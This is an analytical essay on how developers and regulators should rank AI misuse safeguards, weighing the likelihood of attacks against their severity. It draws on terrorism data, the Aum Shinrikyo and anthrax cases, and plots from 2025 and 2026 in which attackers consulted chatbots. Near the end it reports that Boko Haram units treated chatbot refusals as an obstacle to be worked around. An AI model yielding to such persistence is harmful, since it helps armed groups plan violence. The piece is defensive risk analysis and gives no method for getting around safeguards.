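# Should safeguards against AI misuse target the likeliest attacks or the worst ones?

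## How likelihood and severity produce different rankings

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose chatbots and software agents, which answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for anyone with an account. Their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the models to refuse some requests, screen what users ask, and close the accounts of people who seem to be planning harm. These safeguards cost money and hinder honest users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that refuses every question about hacking also fails the people who defend computer networks. Developers, and the governments that regulate them, therefore have to choose which misuse to guard against first.

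Some would first guard against attacks that many people could carry out, such as most shootings and bombings, which need little training, money or organisation. Others would start with attacks that very few people could manage but that might kill on a vast scale, above all those using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Mass-casualty attacks with such weapons have been rare, and published estimates of their future likelihood rely heavily on expert judgement.

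Both schools can say they rank misuse by risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and the European Union's AI Act has nearly the same definition. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the choice of method changes which systems are classified as high-risk.

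### The terms

A misuse pathway is a route from a person's harmful aim, through help from an AI system, to actual harm. The feasibility of an attack is how likely an attempt is to succeed, given the skill, money and time of the people who would try it. Its likelihood is how often to expect a success, which depends on the number of attempts as well. (An easy attack that nobody tries has a low likelihood, and a hard one that thousands try may still succeed every year.) Severity is how much harm a success would do, usually in deaths or economic loss. Multiplying the parts gives expected harm:

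expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm if the attempt succeeds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each pathway and adds up the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker.

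Uplift is the extra chance of success that AI gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. A chatbot gives no uplift if a search engine would have found the same information in the same time, however alarming the chatbot's answer looks. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the risk without AI before asking what AI changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion to their paper, uses the word more broadly. It counts three kinds of uplift: a higher success rate, more attacks, and an ability to go after bigger or better defended victims. All three increase expected harm, but only the higher success rate fits the narrower definition.

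A bottleneck is the requirement that stops most attempts. Suppose an attack has three requirements, with 90%, 90% and 1% chances of being met. The attack then succeeds 0.81% of the time. Making both easy requirements certain raises this only to 1%, while raising the 1% to 2% doubles it. A model can therefore score well on many relevant tests and still give little uplift.

The formula has no term for substitution, which happens when a safeguard blocks an attacker's chosen method and the attacker switches to another. Substitution affects how much good a safeguard does.

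### Skill and harm are separate scales

Discussions of "low-end" and "high-end" threats often merge the attacker's sophistication with the harm the attack would do. The two probably correlate, since severe attacks tend to be difficult. But a person with little skill might attempt a severe attack, and a skilled group might choose a simple one because it is dependable.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole argument around an unskilled attacker with a severe aim. Its "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards against novices in this sense target very severe outcomes, and may do nothing to prevent the ordinary violence that the word "novice" brings to mind.

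Anterola and colleagues separate likelihood from severity in their model of cyberattacks, which sorts attackers into five tiers of skill and has a separate term for the harm per successful attack. They estimate that a publicly available, highly capable AI model would add about $68 billion in harm a year. Some 73% of that comes from the two lowest tiers, through many individually small events. They warn that this share reflects how they chose to divide up the baseline, so it is not evidence that unskilled attackers do most of the damage. The estimate does show that total harm can be large without a single catastrophe. For biological weapons, they use the same formula but don't give a total because they judge the evidence too thin.

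### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare a common hypothetical attack pathway with a rare but far deadlier one. Pathway A has 50 attempts a year, a 20% chance of success, and 10 deaths per success. Pathway B has one attempt every twenty years (0.05 a year), a 1% chance of success, and a million deaths per success. AI raises the success rate on A from 20% to 25% and doubles the success rate on B. On each pathway, a safeguard removes 80% of the harm that AI adds. The last column repeats B with a starting success rate of 0.01% instead of 1%.

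| | Pathway A | Pathway B at 1% | Pathway B at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths per success | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Chance of success with AI | 25% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Deaths per year that AI adds | 25 | 500 | 5 |
| Lives per year that the safeguard saves | 20 | 400 | 4 |

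If B's starting success rate is 1%, the safeguard on B saves twenty times as many lives as the safeguard on A. If the rate is 0.01%, it saves a fifth as many and the ranking flips, even though B's number of attempts and death toll are the same and AI still doubles the chance of success. The two safeguards save the same number of lives when B's starting success rate is 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

History offers little help in choosing between a 1% and a 0.01% chance that an attempt at B succeeds. B would succeed about once in 2,000 years at 1% and about once in 200,000 at 0.01%, so fifty years without a success has a probability of roughly 97.5% in the first case and 99.98% in the second. Someone who began with even odds between the two values would end those fifty years at about 51 to 49 in favor of the lower one. Shifting the odds to twenty to one would take some 6,000 years without a success.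 Counting failed attempts is no better, since B is attempted only two or three times in half a century.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. In the example, that bound is very loose. Fifty years without a successful attack make a rate above about one every 17 years implausible, but the expected toll could still be as high as 60,000 deaths a year.

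Which probability to assign below the bound depends on how one interprets probability. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a frequentist, who infers probabilities from observed frequencies, may assign zero to an event that has never happened. A safeguard on B would then be expected to save nobody. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and revises it as evidence arrives, so the probability stays above zero, but with so little evidence the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that the frequentist view could be abused, because a company that adopts it has a reason to collect little data. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

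Suppose a developer cannot tell whether B's success rate is 1% or 0.01%. The safeguard on B would then save either 400 lives a year or 4, compared with 20 for the safeguard on A. On average, the safeguard on B saves more lives if the developer gives the 1% rate more than about a 4% chance of being correct. That threshold is low, which explains much of the appeal of worst-case reasoning. But someone has to justify giving the 1% rate even that much chance, and the historical record does not provide the justification.

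### Rules that rank without multiplying

Because the middle term is so hard to estimate, a regulator may prefer a rule that relies mainly on one factor. Gasiola and colleagues describe two such rules. Under a severity-first rule, the regulator sets a threshold for harm and estimates probability only for cases above it. A probability-first rule uses a threshold for frequency instead. If the severity threshold is 1,000 deaths, the regulator studies B and never considers A. If the frequency threshold is one success a year, A qualifies with ten and B is excluded. Both results hold whether B's success rate is 1% or 0.01%. This makes the rules easier to apply, but it is also a flaw, because B's expected harm is 100 times greater at the higher rate.

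The argument for putting severity first is that expected harm makes an extreme harm look minor if its probability is small enough. At 0.01%, B comes to 5 expected deaths a year, fewer than many household hazards cause, though a single success would kill a million people. Anyone who thinks a million deaths at once is worse than the same number spread over many centuries, perhaps because a society might not recover, will not want to rank attacks by expected deaths alone. Gasiola and colleagues read the AI Act as putting severity first, since it bans some practices whatever their probability. But they write about fundamental rights, not terrorism, and a legislator may treat certain rights as off limits for reasons that do not apply to ranking attacks.

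Counterterrorism researchers have made the opposite complaint. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, a review of US spending in the decade after the September 2001 attacks, accuses officials of "probability neglect" because they fixated on worst cases and exaggerated what terrorists could do. The review asks how many otherwise successful attacks the extra spending would have to avert each year to pay for itself, and concludes that the spending was excessive. A severity-first rule can lead to the same mistake if the people applying it check only whether an attack meets the severity threshold and never consider its probability.

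### Judging a safeguard by the harm it removes

The break-even question in that review has a direct counterpart for AI. A safeguard on a chatbot can prevent at most the harm that the chatbot adds. In the example, A causes 125 expected deaths a year once AI is available, but 100 of them would happen anyway. The safeguard can therefore prevent at most 25, and crediting it with all 125 would overstate its value at least fivefold.

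Ranking pathways by total harm can also put them in the wrong order. If AI raises the success rate on A from 20% to only 20.5%, A causes 102.5 deaths a year and the low version of B causes 10. But AI accounts for 2.5 of the deaths on A and 5 of those on B, so the same 80% safeguard saves 2 lives on A and 4 on B. It is therefore better used on B, even though B causes about a tenth as many deaths. A's remaining deaths are still a reason for somebody to act, but the useful measures there lie with the police, hospitals and others who can reduce harm that does not depend on AI.

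Clymer and colleagues set up their calculation along these lines. They compare the expected harm in three situations: no AI assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and an assistant with them. For the high version of B these come to 500, 1,000 and 600 deaths a year. The safeguard removes 400, and 100 remain that would not occur without the assistant. A developer needs both figures. The 400 shows what the safeguard is worth, and the 100 shows whether the product is acceptable with the safeguard in place. (On these numbers, what is left over on B is four times everything that AI adds on A.)

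The comparison should also include the burden a safeguard places on developers, users and regulators, which Gasiola and colleagues would weigh against the risk it removes. If B's success rate is 1%, the safeguard on B justifies up to twenty times the burden of the one on A. If the rate is 0.01%, it justifies up to a fifth of that burden.

These estimates hold only if blocked attackers give up or go back to the tools they would have used without AI. Some will find another AI system that gives the same help, in which case one company's safeguard removes less than 80% of the risk. Others will change their plan. If everyone blocked on B turned to A, the result would be about one extra death every eight years. Switching from A to B is far more dangerous. If just one of A's fifty attackers turned to B each year, with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year,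 five times what the safeguard on A saves. People who plan simple attacks may hardly ever make that switch, but treating the pathways as independent when ranking them means assuming that they never do.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined a similar formula that US agencies used to protect infrastructure and found that such scoring can fail to send resources where they would reduce risk most. The alternative, described in a passage that SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes, is for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible measure before choosing one. This is sound advice, but it requires knowledge of attackers' intentions, which is even scarcer than knowledge of their success rates.

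### Evidence about the likelihood of misuse

In real cases, the values in the formula are not given. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the available evidence into three stages, each addressing a different question about an AI system and a particular malicious use. Josh Goldstein works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Girish Sastry was at OpenAI. According to a short CSET summary, the paper covers only likelihood and leaves severity to other research, so the framework can help estimate the first two terms of the formula but not the death toll.

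Plausibility is whether the system can serve the malicious use even once. The evidence comes mainly from red-teaming, in which experts pose as hostile users and try to get harmful help from the system. Other AI models can do some of this probing. Testers can do the work before release, and success on a closely related harmless task may be enough to show plausibility. A negative result is harder to interpret because models often have abilities that appear only with the right wording, extra tools or further training, which the testers may not have tried.

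Performance is how well the system serves the use, and whether it does so better than the alternatives. The evidence comes from standard test questions, controlled experiments, and estimates of how much money or effort the system would save an attacker. One experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the machine-written ones only a few per cent less often, which suggests that someone could fake public opinion this way. Researchers need to compare the system with other tools at this stage, because an attacker has little reason to use one that does no better than an ordinary web search. Ethics limits what researchers can try. They cannot give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see what happens, and laboratory volunteers may behave quite unlike determined attackers.

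Observed use is whether people misuse the system in practice. Companies can monitor their own services, journalists and other investigators can look for public traces of misuse, and incidents can be collected in databases for comparison. Goldstein and Sastry want to use these sources to learn who misused the system, exactly what they used it for, and how often. Actual misuse can differ from what people expected. They recall that in the 1980s, US analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

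Plausibility and performance tests mostly help estimate the chance of success, while observed use is the most direct evidence of how many attempts are made. That evidence is uneven, since monitors could count fifty attempts a year on pathway A, but a developer might wait twenty years for the next attempt on pathway B. If careful attackers escape notice, a database of incidents will also make attackers look more careless than they are. Goldstein and Sastry warn that people who had no use for an earlier system may start using a better one.

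## Aum Shinrikyo and the record of chemical and biological attacks

Long before chatbots, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo came close to being the attacker that worst-case planners imagine. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, hoped to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the government. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) puts the cult's peak following at more than 10,000 people in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere. Followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Peter Bergen's account for the Combating Terrorism Center (2026), and the cult also earned money from restaurants, electronics businesses and yoga classes. Asahara recruited scientists from Japan's top universities, and the cult bought land and equipment and put the scientists to work developing weapons.

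Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first. In *The Great Superterrorism Scare* (1998), the political scientist Ehud Sprinzak counted six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1994, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a newspaper investigation that found at least nine. All of them failed, and the cult turned to chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people (seven in older accounts). On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour, and more than 6,000 people fell ill. Twelve people died that day and two more died later, according to The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025). The last death was in 2020, so published tolls range from 12 to 14.

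Bergen concludes that even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and a great deal of money failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. The death toll supports this reading better than the nearly opposite conclusion of the Council on Foreign Relations, that the attack showed how easily a small group "with limited means" can wage chemical warfare. The Council's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the wealth and recruits described on the same page.

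Still, Aum's results are a poor measure of how hard such attacks would be for another group. A Center for a New American Security case study, discussed in Lawfare, found that secrecy and hierarchy sometimes held the cult back, but that it kept trying after each failure. Police raided its headquarters two days after the Tokyo attack, so nobody knows what a few more years would have produced. But Aum had its first five years partly through luck. A lawyer for the survivors told ABC News that a botched police investigation had failed to link the cult to earlier crimes. A group under closer watch would have had less time to fail and try again.

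### Deaths did not follow resources

Another religious group had tried a biological attack before Aum. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* recounts that the Rajneeshees, a cult in Oregon, contaminated food with Salmonella in 1984. They wanted to influence a local election. Hundreds of people fell ill, but nobody died.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17. The FBI eventually concluded that the sole culprit was Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to secure laboratories. If the FBI was right, a single insider killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum's scientists did in six or nine attempts. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

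Conventional attacks in the same period killed far more people. Al-Qaeda's bombings of two US embassies in East Africa in August 1998 "killed hundreds" (Carter, Deutch and Zelikow, 1998, *Catastrophic Terrorism*). Tucker (2016), in *Toxic Terror*, judges that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more people than the sarin did in Tokyo. Bergen adds a later example, in which a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed.

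These comparisons slightly overstate how deadly conventional weapons are, because they use some of the deadliest bombings and shootings and ignore the many that kill one person or nobody. They also leave out the thousands of people whom the sarin injured and the fear it caused, which Tucker thinks was out of proportion to the deaths. Aum's fortune also paid for the rest of the cult's activities, so the attack cost less than the full amount. But these cases provide no evidence that an attacker who wanted to kill dozens or hundreds of people would have done better with chemical or biological weapons.

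### What the databases count

We can learn little from four famous cases about how often people attempt such attacks. The fullest count comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, which has a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events from 1990 to 2024. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the database. It includes only intentional events that involve actual, planned or threatened violence by people outside a state's direct control. The researchers leave out purely criminal cases and use only public sources.

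Many of the database's "events" were not attacks. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, included failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" among its 517 events. Of the 593 events in the current version, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 65 of those are known to have killed someone with the agent itself. START has begun a separate database for crimes without an ideological motive. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports two older counts of biological incidents alone, both from a 2015 risk review. Many of those incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

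| Dataset | Period | Events | Attacks or attempts | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, ideological | 1990–2024 | 593 | 284 (65 fatal) | 546 |
| START, criminal | mainly 2014–2023 | 71 | 48 | at least 64 |
| 2015 review, biological crimes | 1990–2015 | 24 | not separated | 1 |
| 2015 review, bioterrorism | 1972–2014 | 42 | not separated (1 fatal) | 5 |

The 546 deaths come to about 16 a year worldwide. Public sources don't give a death toll for 28 of the attacks, so the true figure is probably higher. START counts only deaths from the chemical or biological agent. Counting every death at the scene would make chemical weapons look deadlier than they were. In 2006 and 2007, for example, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of bombs that also spread a toxic chemical, and a former CIA officer who worked against the network told Bergen that the victims died in the blasts.

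Chemical agents account for 83.5% of the 284 attacks and attempts. Only 28 were biological, and all of those since 2011 have involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. The recent record therefore contains almost no attempts to start an epidemic, the kind of attack that dominates worst-case planning.

The attempts also come in bursts. Binder traces one surge to Aum in the early 1990s, one to al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and one to the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place around an active insurgency. The first term in the expected-harm formula, the average number of attempts per year, doesn't show these surges. The rate depends on whether any of a handful of organisations is interested, and it can jump when a new one becomes interested.

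The usual terrorism statistics leave out ordinary crime, and this omission matters more than it may seem. START's records of individual attackers, which go back to 1932, include twelve people with criminal motives who each killed five or more. They killed 203 in total, an average of about 17, which is more than Aum killed in Tokyo. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education, so killing that many people doesn't always take much training. None of them came near causing a catastrophe, though. The difficulty seems to rise steeply somewhere between killing a dozen people and killing thousands.

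Binder also has rare evidence on substitution. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots, and in 12 cases they then planned a conventional attack. In 2017, a cell in Australia abandoned a chemical plot to try a bombing, failed, and had returned to a chemical plot when the authorities stopped it. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer to leave such a plot alone for a while, because the attackers could be more likely to succeed with whatever they tried next.

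### The dispute of 1998

American foreign-policy magazines published two opposed readings of this record in 1998, when the databases held much less data and the Tokyo attack was the main evidence. Carter and colleagues, all former US officials, argued that catastrophic terrorism deserved the kind of attention that the Pentagon gave to nuclear attack. They warned that a successful attack could kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, lead a frightened government to cut back civil liberties, and set off further violence. They thought the danger was greater than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, because technology was spreading and Russia might lose control of its weapons.

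Carter and colleagues base their case on what an attack would do and say little about how often to expect one. They proposed a two-tier system in which existing agencies would keep handling ordinary terrorism while new offices in the Defense Department would prepare for the catastrophic kind. Their proposal is close to the severity-first rule that Gasiola and colleagues describe. But Carter and colleagues saw the gap in their case and wanted a non-profit centre to gather data on the relative seriousness of different risks, a job they thought government agencies did badly.

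Sprinzak largely accepted the official claim that many people could make these weapons, at least for the limited number of terrorists who could overcome the practical risks. But he called the official claim that the world was full of fanatics eager to use them "utterly false". Most terrorists have political goals. They want sympathy from a large audience and hope to live to enjoy the results, and mass slaughter would ruin both. Groups also take years to become that violent, and in that time they publish their beliefs and commit lesser crimes that the police can notice. By his count, only two groups had come close to a catastrophe: Aum and an American white supremacist group whose chemical stockpile the FBI seized in 1985.

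He expected the real damage to come from panic after a small attack that killed perhaps a few dozen people. He therefore wanted cheap intelligence work and research into terrorists' motives, and wanted much less money spent on recovering from disasters he thought very unlikely. He also accused contractors, consultants and government agencies of profiting from the fear.

The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests, since both put better intelligence among their top priorities. Most of the counterterrorism budget request was also for purposes other than countering catastrophic weapons. According to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), the administration asked for about $10 billion to fight terrorism in fiscal year 2000 and earmarked about $1.4 billion of it to counter weapons of mass destruction.

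Their real disagreement was over how many groups had the motive. Sprinzak had the better evidence on this, but it does not settle which threat should come first. In the previous section's example, pathway B had one attempt every twenty years and still outranked fifty simple attacks a year if its chance of success was 1%. The small number of people with the motive would be a decisive argument only if those few were also very likely to fail. Sprinzak conceded too much on capability to say with confidence that they were. Aum's biological attacks all failed, which would have been a good reason to concede less.

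### What the anthrax letters changed

The attacks of 11 September 2001 fit neither side's expectations. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people, although it had the kind of political aims that Sprinzak expected to hold a group back. But it used hijacked aircraft rather than any of the weapons that Carter and colleagues feared most.

The letters arrived within weeks. On 6 November the RAND analyst John Parachini told a congressional subcommittee, in testimony titled *Anthrax Attacks, Biological Terrorism and Preventive Responses* (2001), that the quality of the anthrax in one of them pointed to a possible "paradigm shift" in the threat. That was a reasonable inference when nobody knew who had sent the letter. If the culprit was Ivins, however, the quality reflected the work of a government laboratory and was almost no evidence of what terrorists had learned to make. Binder finds the same pattern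 in later cases, where sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon and have all been crimes involving insiders.

By the time the FBI reached its conclusion, policy had already changed. Bergen writes that the letters shaped President Bush's view of the threat because they seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction. Vice President Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than ten times as much on biodefence as in 2001. A government that overrates a severe threat can do more harm than the threat itself. Bergen also ties the fear of weapons of mass destruction to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war had other causes, and Bergen does not try to estimate how much the letters contributed, but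 the toll is more than 350 times the 546 deaths in START's database.

The five deaths and national panic in this episode were much as Sprinzak had predicted. But his reassurance about early warning depended on groups that reveal themselves, so it was of little use against a lone government scientist with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

### What the record can rule out

The 284 attacks and attempts are known to have killed 546 people in total, so none killed a thousand. If each had had a 1% chance of doing so, the probability that none would succeed was about 6%, which is fairly strong evidence that the chance was lower. But most of these attackers were not trying to kill thousands, so their failure to do so is uninformative. If only the 28 biological attempts count, a 1% chance for each would leave about a 75% probability that none killed a thousand people. Even 28 is too many, because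 most people who use a toxin target only a few people.

The frequency of attacks is uncertain too. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds that published estimates of biological crimes and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

Some of the missing cases are probably secret failures. Aum is among the best-investigated terrorist groups in history, yet accounts still differ over whether it attempted six biological attacks or nine. Japanese authorities established that Aum was behind the Matsumoto attack only when they reinvestigated it after the Tokyo attack. A small group that fails quietly and gives up may never enter any database. These omissions have little effect on estimates of past harm, because counting the hidden failures would raise the number of attempts but lower the success rate, and the two corrections cancel. They matter a great deal for future harm,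 because if a new tool raised the success rate to 5%, say, every hidden attempt of the kind that used to fail would add to the expected toll.

Technology is the usual reason for distrusting the record altogether. Carter and colleagues expected wider access to make things worse, and since 1998 biology has become cheaper and the internet has put far more information within reach. Yet START's ideological events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. This is decent evidence against the simple view that more access brings more attacks. It can't show that the next technology will be as harmless, and Bergen, after two decades of crude and mostly ineffective plots, thinks AI and synthetic biology may well break the pattern. (Some plotters have since turned to chatbots, and researchers have run trials to see whether AI really makes up for a lack of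 skill.)

### Too hard, or seldom wanted?

How much harm AI systems could add depends on why there have been so few attacks. If attacks are rare because they are hard, anything that makes them easier could add a lot of expected harm, but if they are rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, help from an AI system would change much less.

Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, says biological weapons are both difficult to make and bad for most purposes. An attacker cannot control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can hardly vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI helps people plan attacks with guns and bombs too, so it does not necessarily make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

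An explainer from CSET puts less weight on difficulty, holding that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. The Rajneeshee case supports that claim if "harm" includes making hundreds of people ill. It doesn't support the claim for mass death, and the Aum case is strong evidence against that version. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report on terrorists' motives and abilities, likewise judges such weapons probably beyond most groups, and names only two that combined the motive with substantial resources.

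The two explanations are not independent, because difficulty both lowers the chance of success and discourages people from trying. A low number of attempts therefore does not show a low level of interest. At least some of the plotters who dropped a chemical or biological plan for a conventional one presumably did so because the first plan was too hard. If these attacks became easier, some of those plotters would stay with their original plan, and both the number of attempts and the success rate would rise. Sprinzak's political terrorists, who reject mass killing on principle or out of self-interest, would not be tempted. Nobody knows how large each group is. Sprinzak wanted researchers to interview former radicals who had considered such weapons and rejected them, and 27 years later Binder was still asking for more research on how attackers choose between these weapons and conventional ones.

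## Plots and armed groups that used AI chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Law enforcement described a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of an attacker using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, had found enough such cases in Europe and North America to study them as a group. A database of plots from 2025 and a set of interviews with former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, cover roughly the same period. All three sources are evidence of what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use. They show that attackers consult chatbots, but contain much less about whether the chatbots helped.

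### Eleven plots or twelve

ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) examines plots in which someone used generative AI to prepare for violence. It leaves out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. The introduction reports "at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots" in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, then says the analysis starts from "twelve violent plots" that chatbots supported.

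The eleven plots are a minimum count for two regions over a fixed period, while the twelve are the cases analysed. The introduction does not explain the difference. The twelfth plot may date from before 2025 or come from another region, or the researchers may have added a late case without updating the first number. The discrepancy matters little here, because both numbers are small and "at least" allows for a higher true count.

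Much more is known about some plots than others. ICCT opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager turned to AI while possibly preparing the attack. They have released few other details, so it is unclear whether the chatbot answered at all, let alone correctly or usefully.

For a sense of scale, Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report of the EU police agency, lists 45 attacks and 486 terrorism-related arrests in the European Union in 2025. About half of the attacks failed or were foiled, and they killed six people in all, as Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reported for the Associated Press. At that rate the EU would have had about 82 attacks in the 22 months to October 2026. If all twelve of ICCT's plots had been in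 the EU, they would equal about 15% of that number. ICCT also looked at North America and the rest of Europe, so the share of cases with known chatbot use is probably lower. (The comparison is rough, since a plot that ICCT counts is not always an attack that Europol would count.)

In an earlier count, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe a "notable rise" during 2025 in their own database of plots and attacks whose perpetrators used AI for operational planning. The rise was mostly in plotters using freely available products to learn, plan and prepare. The uses of AI they describe are close to ICCT's focus, and the two collections probably share cases, so adding them together would be wrong.

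Some rise in chatbot use among plotters was almost inevitable. Broekaert and Webber note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application. As more people ask chatbots for advice, a growing share of plotters will do so too, even if the number of plots and their chance of success stay the same.

### How a case becomes known

A case can enter any of these collections only after someone finds the chats and makes them public. The five cases below became public in different ways.

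| Case | Outcome | How the chatbot use became known |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Attack carried out | Law enforcement announced it |
| Vienna, April 2025 | Arrest | Investigators found chat logs |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Attack carried out | Indian investigators filed a charge sheet |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Attack carried out | The press reported that OpenAI had flagged the chats |
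| Montreal, August 2026 | Arrest | Police made a statement |

Attackers carried out three of the five, but this doesn't mean that 60% of plots succeed. Completed attacks get the most thorough investigations and the most press coverage, while plotters who lose interest halfway get no such attention.

Police are more likely to catch plotters who are careless or talk too much. Arrests also depend on what the authorities choose to call a plot. In the Vienna case, police arrested an 18-year-old supporter of the Islamic State. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs in which the teenager fantasised about violence and asked about explosives. Researchers might disagree about whether to count that as an AI-assisted plot.

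Court records are more detailed but appear later. The Delhi charge sheet dates from May 2026, six months after the bombing. A count made in October 2026 will therefore miss some plots from earlier in the year, and any such count will understate the number of plots in the most recent months. A charge sheet is also the prosecution's account, which the defence has not yet contested.

AI companies see the most because they hold the conversations. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's chats before the mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and Broekaert and Clarke judge that the company failed to act on them properly. They cite a newspaper report that employees had raised alarms months earlier. The public would probably never have heard of those chats if there had been no shooting. OpenAI could disclose how many other accounts raised similar alarms and how many of their owners did not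 carry out an attack, a comparison that outsiders need but cannot make themselves.

Broekaert and Clarke conclude that the small number of documented plots reflects poor visibility, not an absence of other plots. That is surely right about the total, but the effect of poor visibility on the trend is less clear. Police who have learned to look for chat histories will find more of them, and news outlets are more likely to report that a plotter used ChatGPT than that he used a library book. Part of the rise in 2025 may come from investigators looking harder.

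Counts of AI-assisted terrorism also depend on how terrorism is defined, so a school shooting may appear in one count and not in another. European officials are worried about young people who join online networks that glorify violence with little or no ideology. Cook reports that Europol keeps no statistics on this "nihilistic" extremism because definitions differ and some of the acts are ordinary crimes.

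### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, avoided relying on arrests and court files by interviewing the people involved. Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria. The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). She had worked on the group for almost a decade, but getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building, she said in a news report carried in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). The interviewees included mid-level commanders and specialists who had last been involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine.

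Boko Haram has two rival factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. Former members said that both had used several of the best-known commercial chatbots before, during and after operations. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises how each faction set up a specialist unit, which managed paid accounts, put questions to the chatbots and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, came to train selected commanders, and ordinary fighters generally had no access. The trained users treated chatbots' refusals as a manageable obstacle.

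Misuse by a unit differs from misuse by a teenager with a phone because the unit keeps what it learns even if one member is killed or arrested. A safeguard that makes an individual give up after two or three refusals may also do little to stop people whose job is to keep trying.

However, the factions used the chatbots' help for the kind of conventional armed attacks they were already carrying out. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some interviewees said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to ADF Magazine.

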